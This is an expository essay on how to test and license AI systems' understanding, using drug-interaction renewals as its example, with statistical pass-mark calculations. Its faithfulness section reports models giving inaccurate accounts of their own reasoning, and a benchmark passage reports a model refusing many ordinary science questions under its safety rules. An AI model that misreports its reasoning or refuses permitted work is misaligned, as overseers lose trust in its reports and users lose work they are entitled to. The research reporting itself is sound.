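Bloom's levels describe what a question asks for. The psychologists John Biggs and Kevin Collis took a different approach in 1982 and graded the answer. Their scale is called SOLO, for "structure of the observed learning outcome", and it looks at how many relevant points an answer contains and how they fit together. Someone might ask why a patient shouldn't take posaconazole with simvastatin, and get any of these answers:

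| SOLO level | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Prestructural (misses the point) | "Antifungals are very strong." |
| Unistructural (one relevant point) | "Posaconazole blocks CYP3A4." |
| Multistructural (several separate points) | "Posaconazole blocks CYP3A4. CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin. Simvastatin can damage muscle." |
| Relational (the points connected) | "Posaconazole blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up and can damage muscle." |
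| Extended abstract (a general idea that reaches beyond the question) | "This can happen whenever one drug blocks the enzyme that clears another, so check the patient's other medicines too." |

Kelp's man who learned each fact about litmus paper from a different person, and never put them together, would be multistructural at best.

SOLO's levels are more plausibly cumulative than those of Bloom's taxonomy, because nobody can connect points without having them. But this holds only within a single answer. A student can give a relational answer about simvastatin and a unistructural one about warfarin, so a level describes an answer and not necessarily the person or system that gave it.

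A well-connected answer can also be wrong. A system that cleared gemfibrozil by reasoning from CYP3A4 alone would be giving a relational answer, and acting on it could kill someone. "The label forbids it" is a shallower, unistructural answer, but it is correct and therefore the better basis for blocking a renewal.

### Barta's levels

Unlike the two scales above, the one in *Understanding your understanding* (Barta, 2010), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, directly makes the ability to predict outcomes the minimum requirement for understanding. At Level 0, a person has only the vocabulary. They can say that two drugs "interact", but no outcome would surprise them, so they don't understand the subject at all. At Level 1, they have a model that predicts outcomes, but it may be unconnected to anything else they know. At Level 2, the model is connected to their other knowledge, so they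 can work out facts about drug interactions from facts about enzymes or kidneys. At Level 3, they could rediscover the model for the right reasons if they forgot it.

A reader of the post illustrated the levels by asking why a race car sounds higher-pitched as it approaches. Someone at Level 0 answers "the Doppler effect". At Level 1 they give the equation, and at Level 2 they explain that the car catches up with its own sound waves, which shortens them. At Level 3 they've forgotten the equation but can derive it in a minute. In another comment, the test is to ask why the car sounds *lower* as it approaches. A person at Level 3 would derive the usual result and wonder whether the questioner had the facts right. An examiner could use the false claim that posaconazole lowers simvastatin levels in the same way.

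Barta's Level 3 is hard to test in people, who can't forget something on request and tend to think they would have worked out whatever they already know. It's somewhat easier to test in an AI system, because a drug approved after the model's training ended can't have been in the training data. An examiner can supply the new drug's basic pharmacology and see whether the system works out its interactions.

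One reader objected that the levels don't form a linear sequence. He could give the Level 2 explanation of the Doppler effect but didn't know the equation that seemed to define Level 1. Barta replied that Level 1 requires only a working model, with or without the standard equation, and that completing the levels out of order is conceivable but should be extremely unusual. The first point addresses the reader's case, but the second is a guess about people, for which Barta gives no data, and it would be a riskier guess about machines.

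Most renewals need only Level 1, provided the model's predictions cover every drug the patient might be taking. Levels 2 and 3 become useful when the predictions don't cover one of those drugs.

### Three tiers inside a network

All of these scales rely on what someone says or does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes a scale based on what happens inside a model. It draws on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks, and on the old idea that to understand something is to see connections. The scale's three tiers depend on whether a model connects different appearances of one thing, different things in the world, or many facts under one principle.

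*Conceptual understanding* is the lowest tier. The mechanism that counts as evidence for it is a feature. According to the leading hypothesis, a feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. If a layer has 1,000 numbers, its activity at any moment is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The further the point lies along the direction for a concept, the more strongly the network represents that concept.

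Their main example comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and for pictures of the bridge. It reached its strongest activity only when the bridge was present, which suggests that it didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." So the feature helps produce the model's output rather than merely accompanying it. For drug interactions, the equivalent would be a feature that responds to a label warning, a Spanish leaflet about grapefruit juice, and a medication list that includes simvastatin and posaconazole, even if the word "interaction" appears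 in none of them.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features as they happen to be connected in reality. For fixed facts, the mechanism lies mainly in the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a language model that process each word's representation separately. Their weights can turn activity in the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge into activity in the direction for San Francisco, so the model recalls where the bridge is. In pharmacology, a similar connection would lead from posaconazole to "blocks CYP3A4".

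Other facts change while the system is working, and for these the mechanism is an internal model that the network keeps up to date. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A player may place a disc only where it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can change much of the board. Othello-GPT was never given a board or the rules, but it still produced legal moves. It did so even in games that began with one particular move, although the researchers had excluded all such games, a quarter of those possible, from its training.

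Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, used probes to read the state of all 64 squares from the network's activity. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it used the record to choose its moves. A renewal system needs a similar record, because patients start and stop medicines and the dangerous pair may exist for only a week. But Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model can track the wider world because it can track the board.

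*Principled understanding*, the top tier, means having the rule behind the facts. The evidence for it is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one well-defined computation. Beckmann and Queloz rely on an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 comes to 126 and wraps round to 13. The network soon scored 100% on its training sums but did badly on new ones, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its score on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

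When the researchers examined the weights, they found that the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. In outline, it gave every candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score of

$$S(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where each *k* is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a cosine repeats after each full turn. One frequency would be imprecise. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, barely below the 1 that 13 gets. With *k* = 40, 14 drops to −0.61, but another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.99. The network added up five frequencies, and only the right answer gets the full score on all of them.

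The researchers also tested this circuit and the rest of the network separately at various points in training, by switching off one and then the other. The circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The score on new sums jumped later, when a training penalty on large weights removed those answers.

That last step is hard to fit into a ranking of tiers, because the network reached the top one by discarding facts from lower down. In arithmetic nothing is lost, because the rule can regenerate every fact. But in pharmacology, a system that kept the rule about CYP3A4 and dropped its list of forbidden pairs would lose the pair involving gemfibrozil, which the rule doesn't cover. The three main experiments also used different networks, from a commercial chatbot to a one-layer toy model. Beckmann and Queloz cite circuits in larger models too, but none of this shows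 that a network must have the lower tiers before it can reach a higher one.

The addition circuit also does not change after training. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallized" understanding, in contrast to "fluid" understanding, which would find a new principle on the spot. A safety notice describing a previously unknown type of interaction would require fluid understanding.

### High and low mechanisms together

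Beckmann and Queloz concede that finding a high-tier mechanism in a model doesn't mean the model relies on it, because training leaves a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 while others compute its last digit, and together they produce 95. Othello-GPT has a model of the board but also has rules of thumb, such as favouring moves that are common late in the game. Nanda and colleagues noticed that it seemed to rely less on the board model in the last few moves, perhaps because shortcuts took less computation by then.

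A model can have a good mechanism for a task and still act on a worse one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the form of a logical argument, along with other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is believable. These other mechanisms can outweigh the circuit, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Similarly, a pharmacy system might have a good circuit for enzyme blocking and still approve a dangerous pair of drugs because the two so often appear together in prescriptions.

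Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz also discuss, went further towards separating the mechanisms. They identified weights that matter for a few particular inputs but hardly at all on average. Removing these weights suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. On Bloom's scale, this damaged Remember but left much of the levels above it intact. It is hard to imagine a pharmacist with this combination of abilities, but it might even be an acceptable design for an AI system that can consult a drug database.

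Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model is using a unifying principle or many shortcuts, and that the understanding it does have can't justify the trust we'd place in a more orderly mind. So a board shouldn't grade a whole system as "principled". It needs to know which mechanism determines the system's output in the cases that matter, and how often.

### Forms instead of levels

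Understanding may not fit on a single scale. *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Defays, 2026) divides it into four forms. Referential understanding links words to things, such as "simvastatin" to the tablets. Inferential understanding links concepts to each other, and would cover the reasoning from a blocked enzyme to a damaged muscle. Pragmatic understanding means grasping what people intend and how to act in context. A system would need it to realise that a patient who asks for "the usual" and mentions a bad toenail may be taking an antifungal. Experiential understanding comes from having a body and a life. Defays' example is the word "slippery", which people understand partly because they've nearly fallen.

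Defays credits language models with strong inferential understanding, something close to pragmatic understanding, and weak referential understanding, but denies them experiential understanding. As evidence of referential understanding, he cites Othello-GPT and a model trained only on text that drew a recognisable sheep in a simple graphics language. He doubts that this understanding is strong because he thinks the models have no perceptual access to the world, which doesn't fit models that take images. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responded to photographs as well as words.

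Defays isn't sure that the four forms are distinct. If training on language alone produces several of them, they may be degrees of complexity in one thing, and the main division may be between understanding that comes from language and understanding that comes from a living body. The language-based forms would then fall on something like a scale again.

While it is unclear whether a system can have some forms of understanding without the others, a board can list the forms that an act requires and test each separately. Renewing a prescription plausibly requires the first three forms but not the fourth. Testing each form takes more work than a single test at the highest level of a scale, but the single test is enough only if each level includes all the levels below it.

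### Guttman's test

A level on a scale can license an action only if the scale meets three conditions. The levels must be cumulative, so that a system that passes one would also pass all those below it. The level must predict success at that action. Raters must agree on which level a system has reached.

The sociologist Louis Guttman developed a test for cumulative order in the 1940s. Suppose a board uses four levels: defining a drug interaction, catching a listed pair of drugs in a patient's record, explaining why a pair is dangerous, and predicting a dangerous pair that isn't on the list. The table below shows invented results for five systems. The last column gives the fewest results that would have to change for the row to fit a cumulative order.

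| System (invented) | 1. Define | 2. Catch a listed pair | 3. Explain | 4. Predict an unlisted pair | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| D | pass | fail | pass | pass | 1 |
| E | fail | pass | pass | pass | 1 |

Guttman's measure is

$$\text{reproducibility} = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{responses}} = 1 - \frac{2}{20} = 0.90.$$

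By convention, a scale needs at least 0.90, so this one just passes.

System A can define a drug interaction but can't catch one. This fits Bloom's order, because A has stopped at the first level, though people often find such a failure damning in an AI model. *TCMI-F-6D benchmark construction and quantitative assessment of interdisciplinary foundational competencies*, which tests language models on the informatics of traditional Chinese medicine, cites evidence that such models are markedly weak at application. That weakness alone is not an argument against Bloom's order. System D is a counterexample to the order, because it can explain the mechanism and predict new interactions, which is harder, yet it misses a pair that is on the list.

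The conventional pass mark of 0.90 is also much too generous for licensing. With four levels, a scale can still reach it when 40% of systems each break the order once. If the board tested only Level 4 and assumed the other levels, it would certify both D and E, and its assumption would be wrong for both. This hardly matters for E, because a missing definition doesn't harm patients, but D would miss the well-known interactions.

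Reproducibility also depends on how errors are counted. Another common method compares each row with the ladder pattern that has the same number of passes. D and E each passed three levels, so their ladder pattern is a pass on each of the first three, and each row differs from that pattern in two places. This makes four errors in total and lowers reproducibility to 0.80. Even 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the most common result in each column would be right for 13 of the 20 responses, or 65%.

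Averages would have hidden all this. Four systems passed the first level, three the second, three the third and two the fourth, which looks like a respectable ladder. (With one result per level, D's failure could also be a careless mistake, so a real test would need several questions at each level.)

### Are Bloom's levels cumulative?

In 1966, the educational researchers Russell Kropp and Howard Stoker reported on whether the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy form a cumulative order. They had given secondary-school students four tests, each with a separate part for every level, along with a set of intelligence tests. The results supported a cumulative order for the first four levels, from knowledge to analysis, but not for synthesis and evaluation.

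Others reanalysed the same data and reached different conclusions. In 1973, George Madaus and colleagues found that the levels seemed to branch after application, with analysis on one branch and synthesis and evaluation on the other. General ability also accounted for much of the connection between levels. This is a serious rival explanation, because if clever students do well at everything, scores at neighbouring levels will correlate whether or not one level builds on another. In a true sequence, the closest levels should correlate most strongly, and the correlation should fade with distance. Peter Hill and Barry McGaw found this pattern in 1981 once they left out knowledge, which was supposed to be the foundation for the other levels.

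The evidence gives decent support for some order among the middle levels of Bloom's taxonomy, but little for the complete order. Krathwohl expects the evidence for the revised version to be about as good as the evidence for the original, which isn't strong. Multiple-choice exams are unlikely to settle the dispute about the top levels. In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, for example, researchers sorted the questions of a medical school exam by Bloom level and expected most to fall within the lowest three because of the format.

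All this evidence comes from people, who mostly learn the basics of a subject before the advanced material. Language models train on textbooks, research papers and forum arguments in whatever order the training data presents them, so even a scale that ranked students' understanding perfectly would have to be tested again on models.

### Predicting the act and agreeing on the level

There is little evidence that Bloom levels predict professional performance. In *Bloom's taxonomy in health professions education*, Ray, Rudolph and Daugherty (2025) reviewed studies published between 1980 and 2025 on labelling exam questions by level. They found limited support for the claim that labelling improves educational outcomes, and they say researchers still have to determine whether it helps with clinical reasoning or licensing exams. The review concerns teaching, and labels could predict who will do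 well in practice even if they don't improve a course, but a board that wanted to rely on them would have to show that itself. Medical educators have a separate scale, Miller's pyramid, whose top level is what a doctor actually does at work.

Raters also have trouble applying the scale. In *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, Karpen and Welch (2016) asked staff at a pharmacy college, who write pharmacy exams as part of their job, to assign a Bloom level to each of six exam questions. The staff chose the right level 46% of the time, and the reliability of their ratings was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers merged the six levels into three (knowledge, comprehension with application, and everything above), accuracy rose to 81.8%.

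*A Multidisciplinary Assessment of Faculty Accuracy and Reliability with Bloom's Taxonomy* used 30 questions and staff from a whole university, and accuracy was again better with the same three levels. Some of the gain is automatic, because merging levels can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. Merging also puts explaining an interaction and catching one in a patient's record into the same level, so a board couldn't tell from the level that system D could do only the first.

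*On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* (2017) lists 70% agreement between raters as acceptable. That may be enough for balancing an exam paper, but if the same standard were used to license AI systems by level, two raters could disagree about the level of three systems in ten.

Better training for raters would presumably help, but part of the disagreement arises because one student may have to reason out an answer that another remembers. In *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, teachers wrote some questions to test higher-order thinking and others to test lower-order thinking, and students judged which were which. Students who answered a question wrongly, or weren't confident, were more likely to call it higher-order. A language model may have seen thousands of worked pharmacology cases in training, so a question that makes a trainee analyse a patient's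 nine medicines could require only recall from the model. An examiner therefore can't tell which level the question tests without knowing what the model has already seen.

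## Testing understanding with randomly drawn questions

An examiner who can't tell which level of understanding a question tests can drop the levels, draw questions at random from everything the system is supposed to handle, and see how good the answers are. In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) turned this method into probably the most explicit pass mark for understanding anyone has proposed. Their account is ability-based and follows the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that a concept means nothing beyond its practical effects. They think that if everything a system does fits the claim that it understands, we should accept the claim without examining the system's internal workings.

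### A definition with two numbers

The definition gives each question in the scope a probability. The scope includes natural rewordings of a question, so a system can't pass by responding to one particular wording. A scoring function *S* scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer is "ridiculous".

"I don't know" is always a possible answer, and its score depends on the question. It deserves little or no credit as an answer to 1 + 1, but in 2024 it was an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. For a renewal system, "I don't know" means handing the case to a doctor, which should probably score well if the patient takes an unidentified herbal remedy and badly if the case is routine.

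A system understands the scope if

$$\text{average of } S \ge PG \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(S = 0) \le RID.$$

*PG* is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and *RID* is a cap on the rate of ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't set the cap at zero, because no finite test could show that a system never blunders, and because we say people understand things despite the occasional lapse. One way to choose the cap is to decide how many questions in a row the system should answer without giving a ridiculous answer. For a 95% chance of no ridiculous answers in 100 questions, (1 − *RID*)^100 must be at least 0.95, which puts the cap at about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

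Many dangerous mistakes aren't "ridiculous". A system could reason carefully about CYP3A4 and still approve gemfibrozil with simvastatin. But the mathematics doesn't depend on the word, so a board could give a score of 0 to every answer that would cause serious harm. The board would also have to choose both numbers itself, because the 0.7 is only an example and the framework doesn't connect either number to how much harm a mistake would cause.

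### From a sample to a verdict

Since nobody can ask every question, the examiner draws *n* of them independently and accepts a small probability *δ*, such as 0.05, of a wrong verdict. The calculation uses the Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability. If the true average is *y*, the chance that the sample average is at least as far from it as *x*, on the same side, is at most $e^{-n\,d(x,y)}$, where

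$$d(x,y) = x \ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

Suppose that a system scores 0.9 on 100 questions. If its true average were 0.811, *d* would be about 0.03, so the chance of scoring 0.9 or more would be at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A lower true average would make the score even less likely. The examiner can therefore use 0.811 as a lower bound, *L*, and find an upper bound, *U*, in the same way:

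$$L = \min\{y : d(x,y) \le \tfrac{1}{n}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\}, \qquad U = \max\{y : d(x,y) \le \tfrac{1}{n}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\}.$$

The system passes if *L* for its average score is at least *PG* and *U* for its rate of ridiculous answers is at most *RID*. It fails if *U* for the average is below *PG* or *L* for the ridiculous answers is above *RID*. For a fail, the examiner calculates the bounds with *δ*/2, because either condition could fail a system by mistake. Otherwise there is no verdict, and the examiner has to ask more questions.

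| Questions | A score of 0.9 passes if *PG* is at most | A score of 0.9 fails if *PG* is above | Upper bound on ridiculous answers after none | The same after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.999 | 26% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.962 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.924 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
| 100,000 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.0030% | 0.0094% |

The average is the easier condition to check. A hundred questions are plenty to show that a system scoring 0.9 is above 0.7, but they give almost no evidence of whether it gives a ridiculous answer once in 2,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule of thumb is 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. Their bound requires far fewer questions than the better-known Hoeffding inequality, which would need millions to establish the same cap on ridiculous answers.

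### A run with no failures

Anyone with a calculator can work out the bound for a run with no failures. If the true rate of ridiculous answers is *r*, the chance of avoiding one on a single random question is 1 − *r*, and the chance of avoiding one on all *n* questions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 questions, *r* is 0.003. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of answering them all without a failure. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. To show that its failure rate is below *r*, a system therefore needs about 3/*r* answers in a row without a failure.

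Showing that a system meets Leyton-Brown and Shoham's cap on ridiculous answers therefore takes about 5,800 answers, none of them ridiculous. If one of 10,000 answers is ridiculous, their upper bound rises to 0.057%, just above the cap, so the examiner can't pass the system. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives 0.047%, which would pass, so a borderline result can depend on which formula the examiner chose in advance.

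The rule can also be used to estimate the cost of testing whether a system meets the bars in the earlier example. Showing that a system errs less than once in 2,000 cases takes about 6,000 error-free answers, and meeting the bar for fatal errors, one in two million, takes about six million. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that having a person grade an answer costs $5 to $50. At $10 each, the first test costs $60,000 and the second $60 million.

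### Explanations that stand in for questions

A teacher who has seen how a pupil multiplies two numbers doesn't need to set thousands more multiplications. Leyton-Brown and Shoham build this into the test. If a system explains an answer by stating a procedure, the examiner works out which other questions the procedure covers and gives it credit for all of them. The condition for the average becomes

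$$\sum_i p_i s_i + \bar{p}\,L \ge PG,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the scope that procedure *i* covers, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score it earns there, and $\bar{p}$ is the share that no procedure covers. The examiner draws questions only from that last share and calculates *L* from them.

In their example, half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. The system states its procedure for multiplying and gets a third of the literature questions right. The examiner can now spend every question on literature, and any uncertainty about literature affects only half of the overall average. Halving the uncertainty of an average normally takes four times as many questions, so each literature question is worth about four from the whole scope. For ridiculous answers it is worth about two, because that bound shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*. A thousand literature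 answers with nothing ridiculous would limit the rate to 0.3% for literature and 0.15% overall. (Even with perfect multiplication, though, this system would average only 0.67 and miss a passing grade of 0.7.)

The procedure has to be unambiguous, like a program, an equation or a lookup table. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show why with a ChatGPT session from November 2023. They told ChatGPT that event B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did, then asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't settle this, since C could start before B or partway through it. ChatGPT put B first, reasoning that C ended before B. When they reminded it that events have duration, it put C first, with another confident explanation.

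Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that giving credit for unasked questions requires assuming that the system actually used the procedure it stated and that it applies that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers.

### Did the system use the procedure?

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer sometimes doesn't match the method it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 through the parallel pathways described earlier, but when researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models also add by a method schools don't teach, a clock-like one resembling that of the network that learned addition modulo 113.

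An examiner who thought Claude used the school method would predict its answer to this sum correctly but mispredict which sums it might get wrong. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation. Anthropic could find no trace of it, so the examiner would have had no procedure to credit.

Newer models may state their reasoning more accurately. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that how well a model's stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning depends on the model and the task, and that models trained to reason before answering do substantially better than others.

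The study closest to what an examiner needs is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

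$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Crediting a system with all the unasked questions assumes a gain of 100%, but the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations another model gave for the same answer, so they seem to carry some information about how the model decides. But between 5% and 15% of the model's own explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the similar case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women and explained that it avoids taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

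These explanations were ordinary prose, so the results don't show that a precise program would mislead as often. The gain also can't reach 100% if a model answers the same question inconsistently, but this accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models that Mayne and colleagues checked. Still, prose explanations that mislead at least one time in 20 can't support a claim about blunders that happen once in 2,000 answers.

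### Would it apply the procedure every time?

A model that can follow a procedure may stop following it when the wording changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, had to explain a short program. With the inputs 10 and 2, the program's function returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. When the inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range, Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. An examiner who saw only the renamed version would have credited Gemma with arithmetic that it usually failed to use on the original.

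Models also make more errors when a task has more steps. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two numbers and an explicit list of basic arithmetic steps to carry out. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95, even though the models only had to follow the list and do the arithmetic. Many of the models were small and none was among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

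Better models can follow much longer procedures. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a number, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one error spoils the result, a procedure of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p<sup>t</sup>*. Small improvements in *p* therefore make much longer tasks possible.

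The same formula is discouraging when the pass mark is very high. A patient on nine medicines has 36 pairs to check. A system that gets each pair right 99.9% of the time will make at least one error for about 3.5% of such patients. To make an error for only one patient in 2,000, it could get only about one pair in 72,000 wrong. (The assumption of a constant error rate is a simplification. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a reasoning stage made more errors as the task went on, partly because their own earlier mistakes misled them.)

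Most of this problem disappears if the model doesn't carry out the procedure itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it follows it, and says that having an external program run the algorithm avoids the gap. A renewal system could likewise pass the patient's medicines to ordinary software that checks all 36 pairs against a database. The software would run the check the same way each time, and a log would show that the check took place.

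The claim of understanding would then be about the embedded system, the model together with its software. The examiner would still have to test whether the model always calls the software and whether it gives the software the right list of medicines. The zero-failure formula applies to both tests. If the model called the software in all of 10,000 random cases, it probably fails to do so less than 0.03% of the time.

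### Cases, graders and retraining

The guarantee holds only if questions arrive with the same frequencies the examiner used. The system in the earlier example erred on 4% of requests involving a new drug and on no others. Those requests made up 1% of the total, so its overall error rate was 0.04%, which is below the cap. If winter infections tripled the share of requests involving a new drug, the rate would rise to 0.12%, more than twice the cap, although the system hadn't changed.

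An examiner can reduce this risk by separately testing questions about patients who take new drugs, but that group then needs its own 5,800 error-free answers. Kinds of question that nobody thought to include remain untested. The formula also requires independent draws. Ten thousand questions made by rewording 200 patient records provide much less information than 10,000 independent ones.

Graders are another source of error. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the scoring function as given, but experts may disagree about whether an answer deserves 0.4 or 0. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) define understanding relative to a verifier, the person or system that judges the outputs. They accept that verifiers may reach different verdicts.

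Because the cap on ridiculous answers is so low, even slight disagreement among graders matters. If graders wrongly mark one good answer in 1,000 as ridiculous, a perfect system will appear to give ridiculous answers at twice the permitted rate. If they instead miss half of the ridiculous answers, a test of 10,000 answers with none marked ridiculous shows only that the true rate is below 0.06%, which is not enough to pass. Agreeing in advance on a short list of fatal errors would help more than asking graders for finer scores.

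A result also applies only to the system that took the test. Retraining can change any answer, so a new version needs a new test, preferably with fresh questions in case the old ones have entered the training data. Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a test on this scale too expensive to repeat when people have to do the grading.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unfit system passes. The 5% applies to a single test, so a developer who keeps submitting unfit versions will eventually get one through. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed could be slightly over half. A board should therefore count the attempts and require stronger evidence as they add up.

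### The 2024 verdict and the scores since

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models didn't understand any nontrivial domain. They acknowledged that most models did well on narrow scopes such as capital cities, but found that elsewhere the models were unreliable, sometimes ridiculous, and unable to admit ignorance. They illustrated this with the ChatGPT session and didn't run their own test on thousands of questions.

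A comparable test now exists in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a best score of 54 on the current version, by Gemini 4 Carbon. The rise in scores probably understates the improvement, because the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

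Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a main score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave no answer, or only a partial one, to about 10%. To reach a passing grade of 0.7, it needs an average credit of at least 0.2 on that 10%.

Gemini 4 Argon shows how much better models have become at admitting ignorance. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only 4% incorrectly. But its main score isn't among the top three, so it got fewer than half of all the questions right. It would miss the passing grade unless "I don't know" earned a lot of credit, though a board might still prefer it for a job where a doctor can take over the cases it declines.

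How missing answers are scored can determine whether a system passes a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's safety rules made the model refuse many of them, and the testers sent those to an older Claude model. Together the two models scored 93%. When the testers counted the refusals as failures, the score was 56%. If the questions were a random sample, the Chernoff bound would put the true average above 0.87 under the first scoring rule and below 0.66 under the second, so a passing grade of 0.7 would be met only under the first.

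So the best models of 2026 can reach the example passing grade in some demanding domains, and the general verdict of 2024 is out of date. It is harder to judge from these scores whether models meet the cap on ridiculous answers, because AA-Omniscience doesn't separate near misses from ridiculous answers. Fable 5.1 would meet a cap of one in 2,000 only if fewer than about one in 440 of its wrong answers were ridiculous.

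## Estimating mastery from a run of answers

Tutoring software has to settle a small version of the licensing question whenever a pupil might move on to the next skill. It can't give the pupil thousands of random questions, so it has to estimate mastery from a handful of answers. Many programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which updates the probability that the pupil has mastered a skill after each answer. By convention, the pupil moves on once that probability reaches 0.95. Reaching this pass mark for mastery doesn't mean the pupil will answer correctly 95% of the time.

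### Four parameters

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, applied the method to software that taught students to write short programs. Abdelrahman, Wang and Nunes (2022), in *Knowledge Tracing*, set out the standard version, which treats each skill separately and as either mastered or not. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the program infers it from the pupil's answers using four numbers. The last column gives their values for a pharmacy student learning to spot drugs that block each other's breakdown.

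| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery, *L*<sub>0</sub> | Chance that the student had mastered the skill before the first question | 0.3 |
| Learning, *T* | Chance that a student without mastery gains it at each question | 0 |
| Guess, *G* | Chance of a right answer without mastery | 0.2 |
| Slip, *S* | Chance of a wrong answer despite mastery | 0.1 |

If *L* is the current estimate of mastery, Bayes' theorem gives the new estimate after a right or a wrong answer:

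$$L_{\text{right}} = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}, \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{LS}{LS + (1-L)(1-G)}.$$

The top of each fraction is the chance that the student has mastered the skill and gives this answer. The bottom is the total chance of this answer, with or without mastery. The program then allows for the possibility that the student learned something from the question:

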